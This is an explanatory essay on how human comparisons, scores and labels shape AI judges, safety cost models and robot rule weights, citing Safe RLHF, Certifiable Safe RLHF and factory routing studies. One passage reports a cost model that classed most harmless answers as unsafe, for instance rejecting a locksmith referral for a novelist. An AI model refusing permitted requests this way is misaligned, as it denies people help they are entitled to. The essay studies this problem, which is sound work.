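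Lichtenstein and Slovic report that one student, whom Lichtenstein interviewed afterwards, had made every judgment three times. He chose the safer bet over the long shot each time, but he always priced the safer bet at 400 points and the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550. Because his prices reversed the order of his choices every time, no test of consistency could have shown which to believe.

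Economists at first suspected that the experiments were flawed. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic recounts that David Grether and Charles Plott ran a series of studies to discredit the finding, with real incentives and other controls, and found the reversals anyway. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering the question, so the form of the question influences the result. In one experiment, he and two colleagues replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. This suggests that people give more weight to money when they have to answer in money.

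A score from 1 to 7 differs from a price, however. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that people attend mainly to the odds when they rate how attractive a bet is, as they do when they choose. So how a number differs from a choice depends partly on the unit. By the same reasoning, someone who has to state the weight of a robot's avoid zone in seconds may think more about delay than someone who rates how acceptable a crossing is.

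Slovic also describes an experiment in which people chose between two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Sixty-seven percent chose the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Those values implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Everyone saw both programmes together, so the difference must come from how they answered. Slovic's explanation is that people who choose look for a reason they can defend, such as "it saves more lives", whereas people who fill in a number have to work out a trade-off. A safety rule may well be the same kind of reason. If so, it will appear to have more weight in people's choices than in the numbers they give.

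### Seeing options together or alone

Other experiments keep the form of the answer fixed and change only what people see. Hsee (1996) described two second-hand music dictionaries from the same year. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on rationality, gives the prices that people were willing to pay:

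| | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When people saw only one dictionary, they relied largely on the condition of its cover. When they saw both, they could compare the number of entries, and they valued B more. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein call these situations separate and joint evaluation, and they explain the reversals by how easy each feature is to judge without a comparison.

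Separate judgments can even contradict what everyone would accept on reflection. In another experiment, Hsee (1998) found that when people judged two sets of dinnerware separately, they rated a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw the sets together, they preferred the larger one, which contains everything in the smaller.

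*On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), a Marginal Revolution blog post, describes a case closer to rules, taken from examples collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a conviction for a minor offence. Another would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to rate the second candidate higher when they see each alone, but prefer the first when they see both. The ranking changes because people can tell that a conviction is bad without a comparison, but need to see the 1,000 figure to recognise that 5,000 jobs is a lot.

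The same could happen with the robot's shortcut. A user who sees only the shortcut notices that the robot enters the avoid zone, but has little idea whether 60 seconds is quick. If the user also sees a 90-second detour, the time saved is obvious, so the breach may count for less. The road-safety result suggests the opposite, that choosing makes people give more weight to whatever they consider most important. The stronger effect will depend on the rule. If a breach is hard to recognise alone, as when an answer leaves out a relevant fact, people may notice it only when they see a better answer beside it.

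Neither method is always the right one. People who use a chatbot usually see one answer at a time, so scoring answers separately is closer to their experience. But comparing answers side by side can reveal differences they would care about if they knew of them.

### AI judges

Developers now often use AI judges because they are cheaper than people, but the format affects their verdicts too. In the first table, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both the scores and the comparisons, so disagreement between people can't explain its figures. Its scores and comparisons gave different results for 58% of pairs, though they favored opposite answers in only 8.9%.

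Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features distract AI judges more when they compare answers or when they score them. Four openly available models judged answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The researchers first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, wordy or flattering, and asked the judge again. On average, the judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing and 9% when scoring. The results were similar for all three features and for small and large judges.

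In a second test, the researchers wrote instructions that a computer could check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed them. Both answers in each pair followed every instruction, but one also had an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. The judges gave the two answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although ties were allowed. If two answers follow the instructions equally well, a judge that still picks one can base its choice only on irrelevant differences.

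The second test gives better evidence against comparing, because the correct answer was known. In the first, Tripathi and colleagues measured whether judges changed their verdicts, not whether the verdicts were right, and some readers might reasonably prefer a more confident answer. Stable scores also have a drawback, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will ignore a flattering tone but may also ignore a small real improvement. Tripathi and colleagues ran these tests on language models, not people.

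Scores from AI judges also depend heavily on the criteria they are given. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four language models score computer-written treatment advice for 16 fictional patients with type 2 diabetes. In one condition, the judges gave a score from 0 to 100 based on their own medical knowledge. In the other, they also received a rubric (a set of criteria for judging an answer) and scored the advice on each criterion. Diabetes specialists had checked each patient's rubric.

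Without a rubric, the average scores for the study's seven questions were all between 74 and 78. With one, they ranged from 27 to 66. The rubric also helped the judges tell good advice from worse. Advice from models with reference documents scored higher than the rest, and its lead was 1.8 to 5.1 times as large when the judges had the rubric. Both conditions used scores, so Baek and colleagues did not test comparisons. They also changed two things at once, because the judges with a rubric scored item by item while the others gave one overall number. The judges were again all AI models, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about how doctors would respond to a rubric.

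### The same comparison on another day

People's comparisons can also disagree with their own earlier ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people returned after three days to compare the same pairs of chatbot answers. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If people agree with themselves only this often, much of the disagreement between scores and comparisons may come from pairs of answers that are close in quality.

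In a much larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their criminal record. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people would not recognise them. The researchers analysed the answers of 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average.

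When a scenario was repeated, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the scenario. Answers were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed more when the features were evenly split, and someone torn between values still had to pick a patient.

To find out whether people had changed their minds, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much each feature counted. They then divided people at the midpoint on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated scenarios, and how well their models from different sessions agreed.

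| | Models agree across sessions | Models differ across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

For the 55 people with unsteady answers but similar models, the inconsistency looks like noise. They kept using many features in much the same way but sometimes reached the opposite answer. The people with steadier answers relied on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures weighted the features quite differently from session to session. They may have kept reconsidering, or they may have answered partly at random.

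The last group is especially hard to interpret because if someone answers partly at random, a model fitted to 60 of their answers will assign different weights each time, even though they haven't changed their mind. The researchers also divided people at the midpoint, so half of them would count as unsteady on each measure however steady the whole group was. Keswani and colleagues accept that choices alone can't show why a preference changed, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

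A developer training a model on these answers should average over all of a person's answers if the changes are noise, but give the later ones more weight if the person has thought again. The researchers trained models to predict each person's choices, and the best-performing kinds made far more errors for the group that was unsteady on both measures. For one kind, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

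### Teaching people how to compare

If the form of a question influences the answer, a designer can choose the form deliberately. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues take this approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A learning method has to rely on an assumption about how people compare, and a wrong assumption leads to a wrong interpretation of their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people compare to fit the assumption, rather than changing the assumption as is usually done.

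Researchers used a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People watched two short clips of driving and chose one. In an invented example, the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In clip A, it drives three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal and collects none. Clip A has the higher total, −1 against −3. But if there are no more coins, the vehicle in A can finish with at most 36 points because it is now 13 moves from the goal, while the one in B can still finish with 40. Someone who adds up the points in the clip will choose A, and someone who judges the quality of the driving will choose B. A method that assumes the first approach will infer the wrong preferences from people who take the second.

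The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one approach or the other. They displayed the relevant number next to each clip, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

Showing people the number and teaching them to calculate it each made their choices fit the intended approach clearly better. Rewording the question had a small effect, statistically reliable only for the question about immediate outcomes. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one new question moved people significantly towards an approach the researchers had not intended. When people learned to calculate in one game and then judged clips from another, the training carried over for adding up points but not for judging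 the quality of decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder calculation had tired them out. The test of displayed numbers had about 40 people per condition, but the other results rest on nine or ten per condition.

In most of the experiments, the system also learned a better reward from choices that fitted its assumptions. But a good fit is not enough. In one exception, people who were taught to add up points made choices that closely followed that method, yet a system trained on those choices did worse than one trained on choices from people who hadn't been taught it.

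The researchers had also told everyone how many points each event was worth, so they could change how people compared answers without changing what people were supposed to value, and check the result against the true points. A robot's avoid zone has no agreed point value. A designer who tells users to ignore the time saved may get clearer answers about the zone, but has also decided for them that the delay doesn't matter.

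## Can comparisons show where a limit lies?

If people's comparisons were perfectly steady and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a developer could work out how far apart any two answers lie on a scale of harm, but not which answers people find acceptable. That depends on where the threshold lies on the scale, which more comparisons would not reveal.

### Adding a constant

Take three answers from a chatbot, each with a hidden cost that measures how harmful it is. People see two answers at a time and pick the more harmful one. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two costs, such as cB − cA for answers A and B. If we add a constant k to every cost, the difference becomes (cB + k) − (cA + k), which is cB − cA again, so every probability stays the same. Here are three costs, and the same costs with 3 added:

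| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Acceptable if the limit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower scale | −2 | −1 | 1 | A and B |
| Higher scale | 1 | 2 | 4 | None |

On both scales, people call B more harmful than A 73% of the time, C more harmful than B 88% of the time, and C more harmful than A 95% of the time. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that the overall level can stay uncertain no matter how much data there is.

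Training may still produce a definite scale, which can hide the problem. Some developers add a small penalty on large scores to keep them near zero. With these three answers, the penalty pushes the average score to zero, giving −1.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The result would be the same whether people accepted two of the answers or none, so zero would mark the average answer in the data, not the limit.

A few absolute judgments are enough to show where the limit lies. If someone accepts B and rejects C, the limit must lie between −1 and 1 on the lower scale, or between 2 and 4 on the higher one. Because the comparisons have already measured the distances between answers, the same judgments also help to place unlabelled answers relative to the limit. The anchor paintings fixed the experts' rankings in much the same way.

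### An imaginary answer on the line

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons and labels from the same people. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer "safe" or "unsafe", taking its question into account. They could call an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked two answers to the same question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. They ranked the answers for harmlessness even when both had the same safety label.

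The researchers separated the helpfulness and safety rankings because a full reply to "How to become a serial killer" follows the request better than a refusal but does more harm. People also agreed more often on the separate rankings (69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.65%).

The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the labels trained a cost model, which scores how far an output breaks a constraint. For each pair of answers, the error is

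error = −log S(C(h) − C(l)) − log S(s(h) × C(h)) − log S(s(l) × C(l)).

Here C is the cost, h is the answer people called more harmful, l is the less harmful one, and S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley–Terry curve. The sign s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual error for a comparison. The other two shrink as the costs of unsafe answers rise above zero and those of safe answers fall below it.

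Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are also comparisons, made against an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the line between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Calling an answer y unsafe amounts to judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, and the probability of that judgment is S(C(y) − 0), or S(C(y)). Calling y safe amounts to the opposite judgment, with probability S(−C(y)). Nobody has to write the imaginary answer, because only its cost enters the formula.

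Suppose people label A and B safe and C unsafe. On the lower scale, the label terms for the three answers are 0.13, 0.31 and 0.31, or 0.75 in total. On the higher scale, A and B are on the wrong side of zero, and the terms are 1.31, 2.13 and 0.02, or 3.46 in total. The comparison terms are the same on both scales, so the label terms now make training favour the lower one.

However, the labels are absolute feedback, so the limit varies with the standard people apply. For example, one of the 14 categories covers controversial topics and politics. Crowdworkers who interpret that category strictly would put the zero in a different place from those who interpret it loosely, even if both groups ranked the answers identically.

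### Keeping the average within the limit

Dai and colleagues then trained a language model to earn a high reward while keeping its cost at or below zero. They applied this limit to the average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the ideal of keeping every possible answer within it. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. λ works like the weight on a robot's traffic rule, except that it follows from the limit, so nobody has to state it. In the second and third rounds of training, the researchers lowered the limit to −3, which left a margin for error.

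The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, the small language model that Bansal's team also used. From the second round on, they wrote new prompts to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, many of which were also about harmful subjects, crowdworkers called 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful but only 2.45% of the final model's. People also found the final model more helpful. The researchers also tried replacing the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave worse results than adjusting λ.

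A limit on the average cost allows many individual answers to exceed it. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Llama 2 model with the same kind of cost model and a limit of 0. The version they judged best met the limit with an average cost of −0.58, but they report a spread of 16.70 around that average. If the costs followed a bell curve, nearly half of the answers would exceed the limit.

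### Can comparisons overwhelm the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that comparisons can cause harmless answers to be classed as harmful. Someone who compares two harmless answers still has to call one of them more harmful, which raises that answer's harm score. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of labels. A prompt with k answers has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 possible comparisons, so five answers give 5 labels and 10 comparisons, and twenty answers give 20 labels and 190 comparisons.

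Their example has a very safe answer with a fixed cost of −0.9 and another safe answer that people always judge slightly more harmful. The comparisons push the second answer's cost, c, upwards, and the labels push it downwards. With N comparisons and K labels, the two forces balance when

N × (1 − S(c + 0.9)) = K × S(c).

At c = 0.1, each comparison pushes the cost up with a force of 0.269, and each label pushes it down with a force of 0.525. These forces balance when there are about two comparisons per label, as there are with five answers. The cost model would therefore give a harmless answer a cost of 0.1 and treat it as unsafe.

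The example does not match the error formula that Dai and colleagues published. Their formula includes both answers' labels every time a pair appears, so each answer's label counts as often as its comparisons. If N equals K, the forces balance at c = −0.45, halfway between the safer answer and the line. An answer at exactly zero could not stay there either, because its label would push it down with a force of 0.5, while a comparison with any answer below the line would push it up with less than 0.5. The example also assigns all ten comparisons to one pair, although each of five answers appears in only four pairs.

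The objection could still hold in practice. If people sometimes call a safe answer more harmful than an unsafe one, that comparison pushes up at the line with a force of more than 0.5. A developer who counted each label only once per answer would also face the imbalance that Pandit and colleagues describe.

A larger dataset offers some evidence that the zero can end up in the right place. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) collected safety labels for 265,000 question–answer pairs, along with 166,800 comparisons. They also asked people to grade the safety of answers, counting grades of 3 or lower as unsafe. When they compared these grades with the cost model's scores, the model's zero fell between grades 3 and 4. But it isn't clear that this model tests the objection. The researchers describe training it with a ranking loss, yet the formula they print contains only the label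 terms.

### Labels alone

Pandit and colleagues propose dropping the comparisons. They trained a cost model on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless answers that contained alarming words. Of 1,000 answers from a model trained with Safe RLHF, the Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe, while the new one classified 786 as safe. Human experts agreed with about 91% of the safe classifications from each cost model. The older model was therefore usually right when it classified an answer as safe, but it rejected most of the harmless ones. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, for example, it rejected a reply that advised calling a locksmith.

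This large difference does not show that the comparisons were at fault. The new cost model also started from a different model and was trained on different data, which the researchers had chosen to include misleading keywords. They blame many of the older model's mistakes on keywords, but a model trained only on labels can learn to rely on keywords too. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model had matched people's labels about 86% of the time on their own test data, so it may have performed so poorly here partly because the new prompts were unlike those it had learned from.

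Pandit and colleagues also changed how the cost affects training, replacing the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is over the limit. People then compared the resulting language model with the Safe RLHF one on 1,172 prompts. They judged the new model's answer more harmless in 677 cases and less harmless in 455, with 40 ties. They judged it more helpful in 602 cases and less helpful in 503, with 67 ties. Because the cost model and the penalty changed together, we can't tell which produced the improvement. When the researchers set the penalty to 30, every answer they tested stayed on the safe side, but many became much less helpful.

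Without the comparisons, answers on the same side of the line are no longer ranked. A reply that insults the user and one that explains how to build a weapon both get the label "unsafe", and the cost model learns to give both a score near 1. A score of 0.8 then means a lower estimated probability that the answer is unsafe, not that the harm would be smaller. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture degrees of harm.

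The order also helps with training. If every answer a language model gives is unsafe, it can improve step by step only if the cost model gives milder answers a lower cost. Dai and colleagues tested this by replacing their cost model with the output of a safety classifier trained only on labels, and the language model's harmlessness improved much less. Pandit's results show that labels alone can still produce a safer model, but Dai's experiment is the more direct test of what comparisons add because it changed less of the system.

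Severity levels are a compromise, and Ji and colleagues included three in their dataset. Minor harm affects individuals briefly, and they recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups for a long time and requires national or international resources. These levels rank harms without comparisons, and each has an absolute meaning. But a classifier trained on them correctly labeled 85% of moderate cases and 64% of severe ones, but only 47% of minor ones, which are the closest to the limit.

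A developer who worries that comparisons will outweigh the labels could also keep both and multiply the label terms by a constant greater than one. This would give the labels more influence over where zero falls, while still using the order from the comparisons.

### The right order and the wrong average

A cost model can rank all items correctly, classify each one correctly as safe or unsafe, and still let a system exceed its limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) studied this problem with simulated robots. A robot collects costs during each run, such as 1 point per collision, and its average cost per run must stay below a limit. The learning system doesn't know the costs or the limit. It receives comparisons between runs and a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each run.

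In this invented example, the limit is 20 points and the robot makes five runs, costing 5, 10, 12, 15 and 70:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost minus the limit | −15 | −10 | −8 | −5 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Learned cost | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.6 |

The learned costs have the right order and signs. But the true average is over the limit while the learned average is under it, so training would accept this robot's behaviour.

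The Bradley–Terry curve makes this kind of mistake likely. Once an unsafe run has a learned cost of 3, its label error is only about 0.05, so raising the cost to 50 would barely reduce the error. Comparisons don't help much either, because the disastrous run loses every time, however large the gap. Yet disasters may dominate the true average cost, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit others soon afterwards. Li and colleagues found that the standard method produced a roughly symmetric distribution of costs, while the true distribution had a long tail of very high-cost runs.

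Li and colleagues' method treats each label as a comparison with a reference trajectory, an imaginary run whose true cost is exactly the limit and whose learned cost is 0. The imaginary answer in Safe RLHF serves the same purpose. They then change the error for unsafe runs from −log S(C) to −log S(C − δ), where δ is a positive number, so training pushes an unsafe run's learned cost above δ rather than just above 0. They call the region between 0 and δ a dead zone.

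With δ = 1, an unsafe run with a learned cost of 0.5 has an error of 0.97 instead of 0.47, and the gradient that raises its cost is 0.62 instead of 0.38. The researchers prove that if two cost models start with the same costs and learn from the labels in the same way, the one with a dead zone always gives unsafe runs higher costs. They also add a term that rewards the cost model for spreading out its costs, since a robot learns little from costs that are nearly all the same.

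The dead zone raises the estimated cost of unsafe runs, but it does not make that estimate match their true cost. During training, the system compares the share of runs that the cost model classifies as unsafe with the share labeled unsafe, and adjusts δ to bring the two closer. This corrects the number of breaches but not their size, because with a limit of 20, runs that cost 21 and 70 each count as one breach.

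Li and colleagues tested the method on tasks in which a robot had to reach a target, push an object or press a button while avoiding collisions. They compared it with a system that knew the true costs and with one that learned from comparisons and labels without a dead zone. The table shows the true average costs at the end of training.

| Task | Limit | True costs known | No dead zone | Dead zone |
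|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

In the button task, the system without a dead zone exceeded the limit by more than a quarter, although its average cost according to its learned model was −0.51, which is within the limit. A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because this system's cost model was correct 82% of the time, compared with 80% for the one with a dead zone. Across these three tasks and three others in which robots had to run without going too fast, the system with a dead zone kept the average within the limit in all six, while the system without one exceeded it in five.

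The extra safety sometimes made the robot less effective. In the pushing task, it earned a reward of 3.20 with the dead zone, 4.09 without it and 4.77 when it knew the true costs. The size of the dead zone, δ, also needs tuning. A δ of 1 worked best, while 0.1 barely helped and 2 made the robot too cautious.

In the robot experiments, a program rather than people judged the runs. It generated up to 20,000 judgments for each task from the true costs, without errors. Real people would sometimes mislabel a run, and a dead zone would then push a harmless run's cost up harder than before. In a small test, the researchers also trained a language model on human judgments from Dai's dataset. An AI judge gave it a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

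### A limit set by a baseline

A developer can avoid absolute labels by defining the limit as a comparison with something people already trust, such as "no more harmful than the current system." If B is the trusted answer in the first table of this section, A passes and C fails on both scales, because adding a constant shifts the baseline and the other scores by the same amount.

Deb and colleagues develop this idea for a system that repeatedly shows a user two items, such as two chatbot answers, and learns from which one the user picks. They score each item by its probability of beating the best item available. The best item scores 0.5, since it would tie with itself, and the others score 0.5 or less. Each pair adds only the better item's score to the system's total. At every point, that total must be at least a set fraction of what the trusted baseline would have earned by then.

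If the baseline lies half a unit below the best item on the Bradley–Terry scale, it would beat the best item 37.8% of the time. If the system may fall at most 5% short of the baseline, its average chance of beating the best item must be at least 35.9%. A system that always chose an item 0.58 units below the best would just meet this limit.

The system tries a new pair only if it can be confident of staying within the limit. Otherwise, it shows the baseline next to another promising item. This pair is at least as good as the baseline by definition, and the system still learns from the user's choice, which would be random if it showed the baseline twice. Deb and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, this procedure stays within the limit at every step with high probability.

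The researchers tested the cautious method in simulations of 10,000 rounds, with the limit at 95% of the baseline's total. An ordinary learning method fell to 84% and stayed below the limit for roughly the first 100 rounds. The cautious method never fell below 99%, but its shortfall from the best possible choices over the whole run was 1.39 times the ordinary method's. The researchers tuned both methods in ways their proof does not cover, so the results show how the cautious method behaved in practice but do not confirm the guarantee.

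The guarantee covers a running total, so good rounds can offset bad ones. In the example above, three rounds that include the best item make up for one round in which both items are terrible. The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the worse item in each pair can be. This may be tolerable for film recommendations, but not if one of the two answers explains how to make a poison.

The system also needs the baseline's score in advance, or at least a range for it. Comparisons could help estimate that score, because it depends only on how far the baseline is from the best item. But they can't show that the baseline is acceptable. If a hospital's current robots block a fire exit ten times a week, a new system that blocks it nine times a week will pass.

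## Can people say in advance how much a rule matters?

If a rule can be broken for a large enough benefit, it needs a weight, and the obvious way to get one is to ask whoever wrote the rule. Factory software could ask a manager who marks an area "avoid" how many seconds a robot would have to save to justify crossing it. In a factory study by Wilde and colleagues, 31 people drew rules on a map without weights, and the software inferred the weights from their choices between routes. Wilde and colleagues chose this method partly to spare users the effort of setting weights and partly because people may misjudge how a rule on a map will affect the robot's trips.

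### How choices become weights

Most participants were from the engineering faculty at the University of Waterloo, and ten had used the system once before. They saw a map modelled on a real factory, with loading docks, storage, an assembly line and break areas. They drew between 10 and 38 rules each, 21 on average. They then chose between two routes that the software showed them for the same trip, up to 20 times.

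In this invented example, an avoid zone outside a break room has two stretches. The robot can drive straight through both, cut across one at the edge, or go around the zone. The zone's weight, w, is how many seconds the robot must save to justify crossing one stretch.

| Route | Travel time | Stretches crossed | Total if w = 5 | Total if w = 15 | Total if w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 60 s | 2 | 70 | 90 | 120 |
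| Along the edge | 70 s | 1 | 75 | 85 | 100 |
| Round the zone | 90 s | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the user prefers the edge route to the detour, they accept one crossing to save 20 seconds, so w is at most 20. If they also prefer the edge route to the straight one, they refuse a second crossing that would save another 10 seconds, so w is at least 10. Any weight between 10 and 20 makes the edge route the best of the three, so the software doesn't need the exact number for this trip.

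When a route breaks several rules, the user's choice only puts a limit on the sum of their weights. If the same user refuses a 25-second shortcut that crosses one stretch of the zone and also breaks a speed limit, the two weights must add up to at least 25. The zone's weight is at most 20, so the speed limit's weight is at least 5.

Avoid zones start out as bans that the user's choices can relax. Roads that the user draws instead give the robot a bonus for following them. This bonus starts high and can shrink, so an alternative route may break no rule and just use the roads less. After the last choice, many combinations of weights usually still fit the answers, and the software keeps the combination with the largest total. In the example, it would set w at 20, so the robot would not make a crossing that saved 15 seconds, even though the user might have allowed it.

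### What people accepted

Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative to the route that followed their rules. This is weak evidence on its own, because someone who picked the wrong route by accident 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 choices. Accidents are less likely to explain why participants chose the alternative in 44% of all choices and accepted at least one alternative for 62% of the trips they saw.

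The researchers also measured how much the rules slowed the robot down by dividing the average trip time under the rules by the average time with no rules. This ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.55. A trip that takes 60 seconds without rules would take about 109 seconds under the original rules and 93 under the revised ones. About two-thirds of the delay remained, so people had not simply abandoned their rules. But some of the remaining delay may come from rules that were never tested in a choice, or from the software's tendency to assign high weights.

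After each stage, participants scored from 1 to 10 how well they had specified the robot's behaviour. The averages stayed between 7.5 and 7.9, even after people had overridden many of their own rules. After making their choices, however, people whose rules had produced more constraints tended to score themselves lower (a correlation of −0.65).

People who drew more rules accepted alternatives more often (correlation 0.51), but this link disappeared among the ten who had used the system before. Wilde and colleagues take this to mean that experienced users are better at predicting the drawbacks of their rules. If so, people can learn to judge a rule in advance, though ten people are too few to be sure.

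### Had people misjudged their rules?

Wilde and colleagues conclude that the participants had been unaware of their rules' effects. But the choice screen also gave participants information they couldn't have seen while drawing. It showed the duration of both routes and highlighted every zone, speed limit or one-way road that a route violated. Someone may always have wanted robots to avoid the break room unless the detour was very long, and learned how long it was only from this screen. The display may also have changed what people cared about, as seeing Hsee's two dictionaries together did.

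The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no group that saw durations while drawing the rules, and no group that stated its weights in seconds before choosing. Almost half the participants said that, while choosing, they wanted to change their rules, which suggests that they could have corrected some rules directly once they saw the routes.

The participants had not said that their rules were absolute, either. They had been told that an avoid zone is a place where robot traffic is "undesired" and that the rules were meant to guide the robot. The software, however, started by treating every rule as a ban. A person who accepted a breach contradicted that assumption, but not necessarily what they had meant by the rule.

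The procedure could also only loosen rules. Participants could not add a zone for a dangerous corner they had forgotten to mark, or make an existing rule stricter, so the study can't show how often people would have tightened their rules. This limit also affects the finding that the choices made different people's rules more alike. The spread of the time ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22, and the rules that slowed the robot most at the start improved most. Rules that hardly slow a robot leave little time to recover, so any procedure that only loosens rules would tend to produce this pattern.

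Some participants were frustrated at having to choose between two routes they disliked. Suppose both routes cross a zone, and one crosses it twice to save time. Choosing the faster route puts an upper limit on the zone's weight, even if the user finds any crossing intolerable. The software asked how acceptable each route was, but it learned only from the choices. Other participants rejected a route that broke both a minor rule and a major one, although they would have accepted the minor breach alone. The software could not determine which rule was responsible, so the researchers suggest also asking users which feature decided their choice.

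### Stating trade-offs or reacting to them

Some planning software has users set the weights in advance. In *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025), a user who sends a robot to a supermarket for bread and ice cream also specifies what it should do if it can't get them there. Buying the bread at a local bakery carries a penalty of 5, buying the ice cream at the nearest shop 7, and leaving out the ice cream 12. If the penalties are added together, visiting both other shops counts as exactly as bad as coming home without ice cream. Few users would think to check for such implications before choosing the numbers.

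The most direct recent comparison of asking and showing is *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI systems that revise a traveller's written request before a planner searches for a trip. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but accept a 3.3 if meals cost less than $30. The request as written excludes those restaurants. When the researchers added one such trade-off to each request, the same planner found an acceptable trip in 55% of cases instead of 12%.

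The AI systems had to discover a simulated user's trade-offs from at most ten answers, either by asking about preferences or by showing possible trips. The researchers scored each revised request from 0 to 100 on how closely the trips it allowed matched the trips the user would accept. Showing trips scored 9.7 points higher than asking questions with one language model, and 11.2 points higher with another. These gains are large, because even requests with the correct trade-off added averaged only 21.5.

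However, the simulated user never answered with a number or a threshold. The researchers had assumed that people can't state their trade-offs precisely and built this into the simulation, which put asking at a disadvantage. They checked the simulated user's choices against those of 20 people, who chose on behalf of a described traveller. Most people chose a trip outside the request when it offered something the traveller valued, and most kept to the request when it offered something the traveller didn't care about. This answers one worry about the factory study, that people might accept almost any alternative they were offered. But the participants had read what the traveller cared about, so the check doesn't show how well people know their own trade-offs.

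Users can also revise a robot's behaviour in words. The robot in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) turns a remark about its driving into a readable rule, and then into weights for aims such as speed and distance from people. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people watched a simulated robot arm and typed corrections until it behaved as intended, for example by keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers had chosen the intended behaviour beforehand, so the experiment tested whether people can convey a preference after seeing a mistake, not whether they know in advance what they will prefer.

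### Which pair to show

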